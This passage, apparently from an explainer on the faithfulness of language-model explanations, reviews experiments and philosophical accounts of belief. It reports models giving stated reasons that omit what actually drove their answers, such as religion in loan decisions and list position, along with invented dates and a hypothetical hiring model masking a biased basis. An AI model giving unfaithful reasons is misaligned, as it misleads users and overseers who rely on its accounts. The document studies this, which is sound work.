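| ComVE | 58–63% | 43–52% | 23–40% |

The program could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI inputs, and the test failed for 17% to 24% of those it could check.

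Writing the explanation first didn't consistently make it more faithful. In one setup, a network wrote the explanation and a second network then chose the answer from the explanation and the input. In another, a single network answered and then explained. The explanation-first setup failed the insertion test more often on all three datasets (59% against 49% on Cos-E, for example), but it failed the rebuilding test less often on ComVE (23% against 40%).

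Neither test is conclusive for a single explanation. An inserted word might work indirectly, by drawing more of the model's attention to another part of the input. An explanation that mentions only that other part would then be incomplete but not false. Atanasova and colleagues accept this possibility but expect it to be rare. The rebuilding test can also confuse a bad decision with an untrue explanation, because if the model judges the shorter sentences badly, the label changes even though the first explanation may have been faithful. Atanasova and colleagues also warn against reading the percentages as overall rates of unfaithfulness, because a better editor would find more cases and neither test covers every kind of reason.

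Adding random words changed the e-SNLI label for 35% to 39% of inputs. The models were evidently very sensitive to added words, so a baseline for harmless changes is even more important.

### Hidden influences on newer models

A more recent version of the insertion test uses many inputs to deal with chance. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, make decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. For each detail that might matter, a language model wrote one version of the application with the detail and one without it. They also checked whether the tested model gave the detail as a reason.

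In one loan application, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Neither reply gave religion as a reason. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, but in one it was an insurmountable concern and in the other the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it.

With one reply per version, that difference could be luck. The researchers therefore counted how often the decision flipped in each direction over 2,500 applications. Random flips should go both ways equally often. McNemar's test measures the imbalance, which in its simplest form is

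$$z = \frac{n_1 - n_2}{\sqrt{n_1 + n_2}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of flips in the two directions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and an imbalance that large would arise by chance about once in a million times.

These figures imply roughly 220 flips in favor of the minority religion and 130 against. Religion's influence across the whole set is therefore well established, but many of the 220 flips probably had other causes. The evidence doesn't prove that religion decided the application with the two views of debt.

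Repeating the same case many times gives better evidence about it. In an experiment from *Would this change your answer?*, Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, had to choose two shows from a list of fourteen and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model chose it in 30 of 30 replies. In its reasoning, the model explained the choice by saying that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the bottom, the model chose it in 4 of 30 replies. The show was just as famous in both lists, so fame can't explain the difference. Fame may still have played a part, but the reasoning left out the show's position in the list, which mattered more.

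### Asking a comparison both ways

Arcuschin and colleagues use reversed questions, such as "Is X longer than Y?" and "Is Y longer than X?" A model that answers yes to both has made at least one bad decision, whatever explanations it gives. The contradiction alone doesn't show whether those explanations describe how the model reached its answers.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered one such pair about the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it compared their latitudes and answered no in 198 of 200 replies. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 replies, and in many of those it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. The model kept the same facts about both places but changed the standard for comparing them. Comparing latitudes again would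 have given it the right answer to the second question.

Sometimes the changed standard is a general claim. When comparing two California ZIP codes, Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes wrote that the codes increase from west to east, and sometimes, when the question was reversed, that they increase from east to west. These explanations contradict each other regardless of which ZIP codes are being compared.

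The table shows the models with at least 50 counted pairs. The last three columns show the share of those pairs in which a language model judge found each pattern. A pair can have more than one pattern. In a "flipped answer", the reasoning is sound but the final yes or no doesn't follow from it.

| Model | Pairs counted | Changed facts | Switched argument | Flipped answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 51% | 78% | 69% |
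| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 67% | 45% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 76% | 28% | 46% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 99% | 19% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before chat training | 3.25% | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 36% | 76% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | 88% | 41% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% | 14% | 8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 68% | 22% | 32% |

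The other rates were 0.49% for ChatGPT-4o, 0.45% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.37% for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 0.25% with a large thinking budget and 0.04% with a small one. The lower rate may be partly because the model avoided clear answers more often with the small budget. It gave at least one reply without a clear yes or no on 27.1% of questions, compared with 6.5% with the large budget.

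Unusually, in most of the pairs counted for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, the reasons didn't contradict each other, and only the final answer was wrong. A search for contradictory explanations would miss these pairs, even though reasoning that points to one answer can't faithfully explain the opposite answer.

Chance could produce some apparent cases. If a model tossed a coin for every answer, then on about 4% of pairs it would get at least five more answers right out of ten on one question than on the other. Few of those pairs would be counted, though, because the model would show almost no general lean towards yes or no. Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the effect of randomness directly by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.7%.

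Ambiguity is harder to rule out as an explanation. After all the filtering, one of the researchers judged 2% of a sample of question pairs to be ambiguous. That can't account for GPT-4o-mini's contradiction rate of 13.49%, but for the models with rates below 0.5%, some of the few pairs counted could be ambiguous, as the Mérida pair was. When the researchers allowed "N/A" as an answer, ChatGPT-4o's rate fell from 0.49% to 0.06% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 7.42% to 4.76%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell only to 12.81%. Some of the contradictions therefore arose because the prompt required a yes or a no.

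Arcuschin and colleagues also discuss the objection that the order of the names may affect which facts the model recalls, and that the model then bases its answer on those facts. If so, the explanations would be faithful, and the fault would lie in the model's recall. As evidence against this, they report that the argument changed but the facts did not in a median of 18% of counted pairs. However, only the facts changed in a median of 52%, so the objection remains possible for about half of the pairs.

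In one such pair, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking said in 25 of 25 replies to one question that the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and in 23 of 25 replies to the other that *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal*. It always correctly dated *Taal* to 1999, and placed *Puratchikkaaran* before or after that year as its answer required. When asked directly when *Puratchikkaaran* came out, it said it didn't know with thinking off, and gave dates from 1987 to 2013 with thinking on.

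The model seems to have had no date to recall, so it must have made one up each time. Invented dates would also vary, but if they were unrelated to the answer, they shouldn't have supported a yes in 48 of 50 replies. Either the model invented dates to fit a yes, or the wording of each question suggested a date that happened to support one. Arcuschin and colleagues favor the first explanation but say they haven't established the direction of causation.

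Evidence from inside a model also suggests that the lean towards yes or no often comes before the reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations while it was reading the prompt. On types of question not used in training the probes, the best probe explained 67% of the variation in how often the model went on to answer yes. The activations therefore contained information about the lean before any reasoning, but this doesn't show that the model used it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tested whether changing such information affects the answer, using other tasks. Pushing the activations along the direction a probe had found changed the answer far more than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions.

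Arcuschin and colleagues deliberately chose obscure subjects, which may have raised the rates. According to *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), unfaithful reasoning is more likely when the model's initial belief about the answer is weak. Contradictions may therefore be less common on familiar subjects.

The newest models in the comparison date from the first half of 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated it on models released in 2026. Related tests suggest that the lean hasn't gone away. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models, mostly open ones, questions such as whether someone who is probably at a party might be there. Most models favored one answer, either yes or no, regardless of the logic. The researchers measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where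 the right answer was yes and where it was no, and took the lower figure as its score. Only 9 models beat chance.

Four recent Anthropic models did better on a different test, but not perfectly. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave them 18 dilemmas, each with two lettered options, then swapped the options. Even at maximum thinking effort, with 40 replies per dilemma, each model kept choosing the same letter on three or four dilemmas, and so reversed its actual choice. Neither study compared the explanations, so we don't know how often these newer models also changed their reasons to fit the new choice.

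### Further observations that would identify the cause

More than one of the causes below can apply to the same pair, and confirming any of them takes new runs of the model.

| Possible cause | Observation that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Random variation | Replies to the same input contradict each other as often as replies to the two different inputs. |
| Sensitivity to irrelevant wording | Rewordings that keep the meaning produce the contradiction as often as the original change of input did. |
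| Ambiguous wording | The contradiction disappears when the prompt fixes the meaning, for example by naming the boundary to use for a city. |
| Different facts recalled | The contradiction disappears when the prompt supplies the relevant facts. |
| Faulty decision, faithful explanation | Correcting the false claim in the explanation corrects the answer, and changing details that the explanation omits has no effect. |
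| Sound decision, unfaithful explanation | The right answer survives when the stated reason no longer applies, but changes when a different, valid reason no longer applies. |
| Unstated influence on the answer | Over many replies, changing a detail that the explanation omits changes the answer, as moving *Phineas and Ferb* down the list did. |
| Answer settled before the explanation | A probe predicts the answer before the model writes any reasons, and changing the activations it reads changes both the answer and the reasons that follow. |

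## What would make a stated reason a belief?

Even if researchers made all of these observations for WT5's dirt bike explanations and ruled out chance and ambiguity, they wouldn't know whether the model believes that a dirt bike is a motorbike, believes that it isn't, believes both, or has no belief about it. That depends partly on what happens inside the model and partly on what counts as a belief. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. Most philosophers would accept this definition, but they disagree about what it takes to regard something as true.

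The claim about the world is the easier one to start with, because believing it takes no self-knowledge.

### Stored representations

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most philosophers of mind accept some form of representationalism, the view that a believer has something in her mind that stands for the fact she believes. In the entry's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and doesn't think about it again for several days. Then a video about molluscs reminds Kai of the fact, and Kai mentions it to their daughter. On this view, Kai's memory held a representation of the fact all along, and that representation helped to cause the remark.

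A stored representation counts as a belief only if it is also available for drawing conclusions and for working out how to get what one wants. Jerry Fodor, a leading representationalist, took such a representation to be a sentence in an inner "language of thought", and philosophers say that sentences with this role are in the "belief box".

For WT5, the question is then whether the network represents dirt bikes as motorbikes, and whether that representation affects its other answers, such as whether the man in the caption needs fuel. The printed explanation can't settle this, because training on e-SNLI taught WT5 to write "X is a Y" with the label entailment, and that habit, together with the words in the caption and the hypothesis, may have been enough to produce it.

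On the representationalist view, WT5 believes both sentences if the network contains working representations of both, since two contradictory sentences can be stored in the same memory until something compares them. WT5 believes neither if the network represents neither, however often it writes them.

Some representationalists think beliefs are more like maps than sentences, which would make contradictions harder to store. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else, and a single map can't show it in two places. A map of vehicle types would have to put dirt bikes either inside or outside the motorbike region. A model that believed both that dirt bikes are motorbikes and that they aren't would need two maps and some way of switching between them.

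Eric Mandelbaum accepts far more conflict between beliefs than that. According to *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), he holds that someone who hears that dogs are made of paper believes it, even after she rejects it as obviously false. On his view, she believes it because her mind stores the sentence, which starts to influence her thinking. She also still believes that dogs are not made of paper.

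### Patterns of dispositions

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, compares believing something to having a character trait. A hot-tempered person tends to get angry at small provocations and cool off slowly, and being hot-tempered is nothing more than having such tendencies. In the same way, someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge tends to say so, look there when she wants a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest, conclude that there is beer in the house, and feel surprised if she finds the fridge empty.

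Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster a dispositional stereotype. It includes dispositions to behave, to draw conclusions and to have conscious experiences. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. A man who is stingy with his beer may tell his guest that he has none, but we wouldn't deny that he believes he has some, because his stinginess explains this departure from the stereotype and he fits the rest of it.

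Many people match a stereotype only in part. Schwitzgebel gives the example of Ellen, who studied Spanish in high school and agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly treats words such as "anarquista" as masculine when they refer to a man. Another of his examples is Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to her husband and friends, but when the boy comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she accuses him and sees through his denials.

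Schwitzgebel holds that Ellen and Geraldine are in between believing and not believing, which is different from being unsure. Someone unsure about an election might put a candidate's chances at 60%, but in some situations Geraldine is quite confident that her son smokes, and in others she is quite confident that he doesn't. Once we have described how she is disposed to act, think and feel in each situation, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

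On this account, whether WT5 believes that dirt bikes are motorbikes depends on what else it does. If it treated them as motorbikes in questions about engines, fuel and licences, and denied that they were motorbikes only when the hypothesis contained the word "riding", it would be close to believing it. If its answers were more evenly divided, an accurate description would have to list them, as with Ellen.

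However, Ellen's exceptions follow a recognisable pattern, since she hasn't connected things she already knows, and a moment's thought would correct her. A switch from "on a motorbike" to "riding a motorbike" is much stranger. Schwitzgebel writes that a mixture of dispositions is more puzzling the less it resembles a familiar pattern, and that we would have to call the most extreme mixtures insanity. He also concedes that there would be little point in talking about belief if cases like Ellen's were the norm.

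The conflict might also be only about how to use a word. Schwitzgebel imagines a man, Joe, who knows that his fridge is packed with Budweiser but doesn't think that Budweiser is a beer. Joe is in between believing and not believing that there is beer in his fridge. WT5 could likewise represent dirt bikes consistently, including their engines and knobbly tyres, and be inconsistent only in what it calls them. "A woman is not a person" is harder to explain this way.

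The stereotype includes conscious experiences, which a language model may not have. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a later proposal by Schwitzgebel that deals with this problem by defining a state called belief\*, which involves dispositions to behave and reason but none to feel. Among other things, a model with belief\* consistently outputs a claim, or text that fits it, when someone asks about the claim directly. WT5's two explanations are inconsistent, but neither hypothesis was a direct question about whether a dirt bike is a motorbike.

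Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject Schwitzgebel's account. The main dispute is whether a belief is the pattern in what someone does or the cause of that pattern. The two are hard to separate in practice for people, but researchers can look inside a language model and could find the pattern without a single underlying cause.

### Predicting and interpreting

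Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes how we predict each other's behaviour. We assume that a person is rational, work out what she ought to believe and want given her situation, and expect her to act accordingly. Dennett calls this the intentional strategy, and holds that anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer in the fullest sense. The strategy also works modestly for a thermostat, but predicts only that it will turn off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough.

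The strategy starts by assuming that nobody believes two contradictory things, and we weaken that assumption as the evidence requires. A false belief needs a story to explain it. Dennett tells of a biologist who got a call from a man in a bar who wanted to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds. When the biologist said they aren't, the man swore and hung up. Dennett thinks it would take quite a story to persuade us that the man really believed they were.

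If we attribute to WT5 the belief that dirt bikes are motorbikes, we would predict entailment for both hypotheses. We would be right about "A man is on a motorbike" and wrong about "The man is riding a motorbike". If we attribute the opposite belief, we would predict contradiction for both and be right only about "The man is riding a motorbike". Each attribution correctly predicts one of the two labels, so this pair gives us no reason to prefer either.

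Asking WT5 a few hundred more questions about dirt bikes might show whether it believes the reasons it gives. If attributing one belief to WT5 predicted 95% of its answers, then on Dennett's account we could say that it has that belief and occasionally lapses. If a rule about wording predicted more of them, such as a rule based on which words the hypothesis shares with the premise, it would be better to predict WT5's answers from how it was trained, and attributing a belief would add nothing.

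Dennett also warns that language makes beliefs sound more exact than they are. People often have to put vague convictions into precise words, much like a customer who orders baked beans and is surprised to be asked how many. WT5 had to write an explanation for every pair, and training had taught it to write short general statements. Its explanation "A dirt bike is a motorbike" may therefore be far more definite than whatever produced the label.

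Donald Davidson held that a belief exists only as part of a largely coherent set of beliefs. He imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and must work out what her words mean and what she believes at the same time. The interpreter can do this only by assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and that they fit together. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains that, on Davidson's view, attributing beliefs correctly therefore requires attention to norms of coherence and rationality.

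On Davidson's account, whether WT5's explanations express beliefs about motorbikes depends partly on what "motorbike" means in them. If WT5's other statements about motorbikes and dirt bikes were generally sensible, an interpreter could treat one contradiction as a slip. If they included claims that motorbikes have no wheels and that people eat them, the interpreter would have no reason to think that the word meant motorbike, and "A dirt bike is a motorbike" would not express a belief about dirt bikes.

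Davidson's later essay *Incoherence and Irrationality* separates disagreement with other people's standards from inconsistency with a person's own. A model that always denied that dirt bikes are motorbikes would only disagree with most English speakers. WT5 contradicts itself, which is the kind of irrationality Davidson found difficult to explain.

Dennett and Davidson both accept that two incompatible interpretations can sometimes be equally good. When they are, there may be no fact about which belief the speaker has. That might be the right conclusion about WT5 if its other answers were also evenly divided.

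### Standards for language models

People's behaviour can reveal their confidence if the incentives are right. For example, an experimenter can ask someone how likely an event is and promise to pay her $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if it happens and $1-x^2$ dollars if it doesn't, where $x$ is the probability she announces. If she really thinks the probability is $p$, she can expect to earn

$$p\left[1-(1-x)^2\right] + (1-p)\left[1-x^2\right]$$

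The slope of this expression with respect to $x$ is $2(p-x)$, so she expects to earn the most by announcing exactly what she thinks. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this method doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and might not want it. But researchers can read and change a model's internal activations, which they can't do nearly as well with a brain.

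Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs inside the model. They ask whether a network marks sentences as true or false while it computes, and uses the mark in deciding what to write. They give four criteria for counting such a mark as belief-like, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The model marks most sentences correctly on questions where we would expect it to know the answer.
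- **Coherence.** The marks are logically consistent, and they don't change when a sentence is rephrased with the same meaning. If they are degrees of confidence, those for a sentence and its negation add up to 1.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the marks works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use.** The marks guide what the model writes, in the way that beliefs would.

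Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal mark of truth by changing the mark and checking whether the model's output changes. In one of their illustrations, a model recommends an umbrella to someone who doesn't want to get wet. Researchers then push its internal mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the mark. The equivalent test on WT5 would be to push the mark for "a dirt bike is a motorbike" towards false and see whether the label changes from entailment to contradiction.

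The criteria apply to something inside the model, so two contradictory explanations don't automatically violate any of them. If WT5 marks both sentences as true, it fails on coherence. If it marks "a dirt bike is a motorbike" as true in both runs but still writes the denial in one of them, the marks are coherent, but the model may fail on use because it has written something it marks as false. If the marks can be read for cities but not for vehicles, it fails on uniformity. The contradiction hardly affects accuracy, which concerns a large set of settled facts. Whether a dirt bike is a motorbike depends on the definition of "motorbike", so the sentence would be a poor test item.

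The method used to detect a model's beliefs can also make them seem contradictory when they aren't. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes, built by other researchers, that separated true sentences from false ones with over 80% accuracy. Their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the test included sentences with "not". The dirt bike explanations are a sentence and its negation, so a probe of this kind might wrongly indicate that WT5 believes both.

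Even perfect coherence would not be enough to make a stated reason a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein note that sorting sentences by "most Westerners believe this" could be almost as coherent as sorting them by "this is true". A model could track popular opinion, never contradict itself, and still have no representation of what is true.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open which standards apply to beliefs over time, but they accept that a model may temporarily update its beliefs based on what it reads in a prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reports that prompts sometimes do appear to change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts an earlier one may be honest. This could justify a contradiction by a model that has just read a legal definition of "motorbike". WT5 read the two hypotheses in separate runs, with the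 same weights and no memory of the other run. A change of belief is a poor justification for its contradiction, because the change from "on" to "riding" contains no evidence about what dirt bikes are.

### Does a contradiction rule out belief?

People sometimes sincerely deny things they believe, so a model that gives contradictory explanations may still believe one or both of them. The logician Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on axioms that turned out to be inconsistent, but nobody concludes that he had no beliefs about numbers.

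The philosopher David Lewis described a more ordinary case in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments, which guided him in different situations and never all at once. When he noticed the inconsistency, he concluded that both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

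Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) developed the idea by tying beliefs to action. Roughly, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would get you what you want if it were true. A person can have several sets of such dispositions, each consistent, and act on different sets in different circumstances. Andy Egan's *Seeing and Believing* (2008) argued that this division can even be an advantage. If our senses sometimes give us false beliefs before we can check them, it is safer for those beliefs to guide only part of what we do.

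Davidson also proposed that an irrational person's mind is divided. In a Japanese paper on explaining irrational beliefs, Ota (2005) objects that this seems inconsistent with Davidson's own view that beliefs depend on the whole they belong to. The objection is less serious if each part of the mind is large and coherent enough to make sense by itself, as Lewis's beliefs about Princeton were.

O'Brien (2006), in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, thinks that Davidson's demand for consistency is too strong. He imagines a community whose moral code leads people to believe whatever anyone tells them. They end up with contradictory beliefs on many subjects, but we can understand them because we know how they came by those beliefs. Language models learn from the writing of many people who disagree, so their contradictions might be intelligible for a similar reason. A defender of Davidson could reply that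 we have to find the community coherent on most everyday matters before we can tell what anyone has told them.

Calling WT5's two explanations "fragments", like Lewis's divided beliefs, helps explain them only if we can say in advance which situations bring out which belief, and show that each belief guides more than one answer. Lewis's belief about the railway would have affected how he drew a map, gave directions and judged where the sun would set. If WT5 denied that dirt bikes are motorbikes in every question about riding, and drew the right conclusions from that, we would have some reason to speak of a fragment, but one sentence about one caption is not enough evidence.

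The newer models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested are a harder case. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually gave a different length for *The Great Hunt* depending on the order of the question. Each figure was fairly stable and tied to one order, as a fragment of belief should be. But both figures supported answering yes, and a general tendency to answer yes explains that more simply than two beliefs about the same book.

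Claude 3.7 Sonnet's shifting dates for the film *Puratchikkaaran* look even less like beliefs. The argument from contradiction works here because the model had no settled date even when asked directly. It wouldn't show that the model lacks beliefs about *Taal*, the other film in the comparison, because the model never changed that film's date.

If the words mean the same in both situations, a contradiction shows that the model has no single settled belief guiding it in both. What else the contradiction shows depends on the account of belief.

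| Account | Conflict it allows | What would show that there is no belief |
|---|---|---|
| Stored representations | Any amount, if each representation does its work | Nothing in the network carries the content, or what carries it has no effect on reasoning or answers |
| Dispositions | A mixture, which counts as in-between belief | Answers and inferences that vary without any recognisable pattern |
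| Prediction (Dennett) | Lapses that leave the predictions mostly right | A rule about wording that predicts the answers better |
| Coherence (Davidson) | Local conflicts against a largely coherent background | So much conflict that the words can't be interpreted |
| Fragmented belief | Any amount between fragments, but little within one | No situation in which the model is stable |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Some, as a matter of degree | No internal mark that is reasonably accurate, coherent, uniform and used |

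How a believer responds to a contradiction may also matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites philosophers who hold that believing something requires the ability to revise it rationally. Lewis revised his beliefs when he compared them. A chat model may do so too when a user points out a contradiction, but the correction ordinarily lasts only for that conversation. The weights don't change, so the next user may get the original contradiction. Whether a model ought to be consistent in the way a person should is a separate question, because a system could lack beliefs without breaking any rule.

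### Playing a role

Murray Shanahan and others have suggested that a language model is better understood as playing characters than as having opinions. A prompt suggests a kind of speaker, and the model continues the text as that speaker would. On this view, WT5's explanation is what an e-SNLI annotator might have written, and it belongs to the annotator WT5 imitates. Real annotators differ, so WT5 could imitate one who counts dirt bikes as motorbikes and then one who doesn't.

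In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds support the idea with a game of twenty questions. The model says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. When the user gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. A person playing honestly would have had one object in mind from the start, but the model appears not to have committed to any.

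(A current reasoning model could write down an object in its thinking before the game starts, which would fix the answer as long as that text stayed in its context.)

Shanahan argued that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that what a model does doesn't settle how it does it, and that a system trained for one purpose may track the truth as a means to that purpose. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, not for believing truths, yet we believe many truths because they help us. Similarly, a network may find it easier to predict what people write about dirt bikes if it represents what dirt bikes are.

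A versatile actor also needs knowledge that doesn't belong to any of her characters. She has to know something about engines to play either a mechanic or a liar who pretends to be one. Herrmann and Levinstein make the related point that true beliefs would help a model whether it aimed to inform or to deceive. If changing one internal representation of dirt bikes changed what every character the model played said about them, it would be natural to attribute the belief to the model itself.

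Ward and colleagues instead treat the character as something measurable. They define character traits, including coherent beliefs, as patterns in what a model writes, and say that a model acts as a consistent character if those patterns are stable. In their experiments, truthfulness was stable over a conversation in some contexts, while in others it mirrored the model's earlier answers. If the same character appeared in every conversation, its beliefs would matter to users as much as the model's own beliefs would, but users can't rely in that way on a character that follows whatever came before.

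Role play can also explain too much, since we could account for any contradiction by supposing that the speaker changed. Both dirt bike prompts set the same task, on the same caption, in the same format. Nothing in them called for a change of speaker, and our only evidence of one would be the contradiction we were trying to explain. The game of twenty questions supports the simpler conclusion that a model can play one speaker throughout without settling that speaker's opinions in advance.

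Smith and colleagues discuss the same uncertainty in tests of deception, where researchers often tell a model to play a deceptive character. They argue that it is unclear whether the model is then trying to deceive anyone or just following instructions. A stated reason raises a similar problem even when the prompt doesn't assign a role, because training has already taught chat models to play a helpful assistant, and giving reasons is part of that role.

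### Asserting and accepting

People can assert things they don't believe, as when they lie. They can also sincerely assert something without fully believing it. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but tend to act as if their own were superior. He places them between believing and not believing. A model that readily gives an explanation but doesn't apply it in its other answers would be in a similar position.

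Philosophers also distinguish belief from acceptance, which is a decision to treat something as settled for a particular purpose. According to Bas van Fraassen, a scientist may base her research on a theory without thinking it is literally true. In an opposite example from Michael Bratman, someone believes a ladder is stable but, because a fall would be serious, doesn't accept that it is until she has checked.

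Accepting contradictory things for different purposes can be reasonable. An insurance clerk may treat dirt bikes as motorbikes under one policy and not under another, whatever she thinks they are. A chat model that follows the two policies will also write contradictory reasons, and neither reason is evidence of what the model believes.

WT5's explanations are harder to excuse as acceptance, because the caption, the task and the purpose were the same both times. A clerk who switched definitions under those conditions would be making a mistake. It is also doubtful that WT5 decided to treat anything as settled. Even "assertion" may be too strong, if it means putting a sentence forward as true. The safest description is that WT5 wrote what its training had made likely.

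For a more capable model, a change of purpose can help separate belief from acceptance. If the clerk's policy is withdrawn, she no longer has a reason to call a dirt bike a motorbike, but she still has her belief about dirt bikes and can share it if a friend asks. A model's stated reason is a better candidate for a belief if the model still gives it when the user changes the task, removes the instructions and has no stake in the answer.

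### Believing that it was the reason

Even if WT5 believes that a dirt bike is a motorbike, it may not believe that this is why it chose entailment. Its training did not require it to represent how it reached an answer, so the simplest conclusion is that WT5 has no belief about its decision.

Chat models do write sentences such as "I chose this because", so for them the question can't be dismissed so easily. A speaker can still believe a reason that is false. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) collects many examples of people misreporting their own reasons. In one study, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, virtually all denied that it had any effect.

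The shoppers gave their reasons sincerely. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by applying a common theory of why anyone would make them, such as that shoppers choose the better fabric, rather than by observing what happened in their own minds. In several experiments, outsiders who only heard about the situation guessed the same reasons that participants gave.

The shoppers' case closely resembles Qwen3-8B's. The model said it chose *Phineas and Ferb* for its popularity, when the show's position in the list mattered more. The shoppers' case shows that an unfaithful explanation can be sincere, but not that the model's was. We say the shoppers believed their reason because they stood by it when questioned and would presumably have acted on it later.

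In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of these trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected instead. Participants noticed at once in only about 13% of the swapped trials. The figure was no more than 26% even when the researchers included those who said afterwards that they had suspected something.

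Those who didn't notice usually explained why they had chosen the face they were holding. Some cited features that only that face had, such as earrings, which can't have been why they chose the original face. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

Similarly, when Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed reasoning models into a new decision, the models' written reasons often defended the decision without mentioning what had caused it. In both experiments, the speaker had information about which choice to defend but apparently none about where it came from.

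A model could therefore have beliefs about its reasons without knowing what they are. On the representationalist account, it would need an internal representation that it chose this answer for this reason, and the representation would have to guide other things it says about itself. To count as self-knowledge, the representation would also have to depend on how the model made the decision. Researchers could test this by changing the cause of a decision while keeping the decision the same. If the model gave the same reason each time, it would be applying a general theory of such decisions, as the shoppers did.

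Herrmann and Levinstein give an example of why the difference matters. A company might use a language model to interview job candidates, recommend whom to hire and justify its recommendations. The model could base a recommendation on race or gender but justify it on other grounds. Those grounds might have had no effect on the recommendation, even if the model marked each one as true of the candidate and met all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for every sentence it wrote.

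## Do a model's reasons predict its answers to other questions?

Jang and colleagues found WT5's pair of contradictory dirt bike explanations by searching for failures, so we can't judge from it how far a reader can usually rely on a model's reasons. To find that out, researchers need to test models on related questions that weren't picked to make them contradict themselves.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, built a test of this kind. Their main example is the question "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" (A BLT is a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich.) GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that bacon is pork. After reading this, most people would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

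### Precision and generality

The test starts with a question, the model's answer and its explanation. Another language model, or the same one, reads these and writes related questions. A human reader then uses the explanation to predict how the first model would answer each related question, or decides that it doesn't give enough information to predict the answer. The researchers then ask the first model the related questions and compare its answers with the reader's predictions.

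Write $C^*$ for the set of related questions that the explanation settles, $h_e(x')$ for the answer that a reader infers from explanation $e$ to a related question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ for the answer the model actually gives. Simulation precision is the share of these questions on which the two agree:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h_e(x') = o_{x'}\right]$$

Simulation generality measures how varied the questions are. It is one minus their average similarity, where $\alpha$ is some measure of how similar two questions are:

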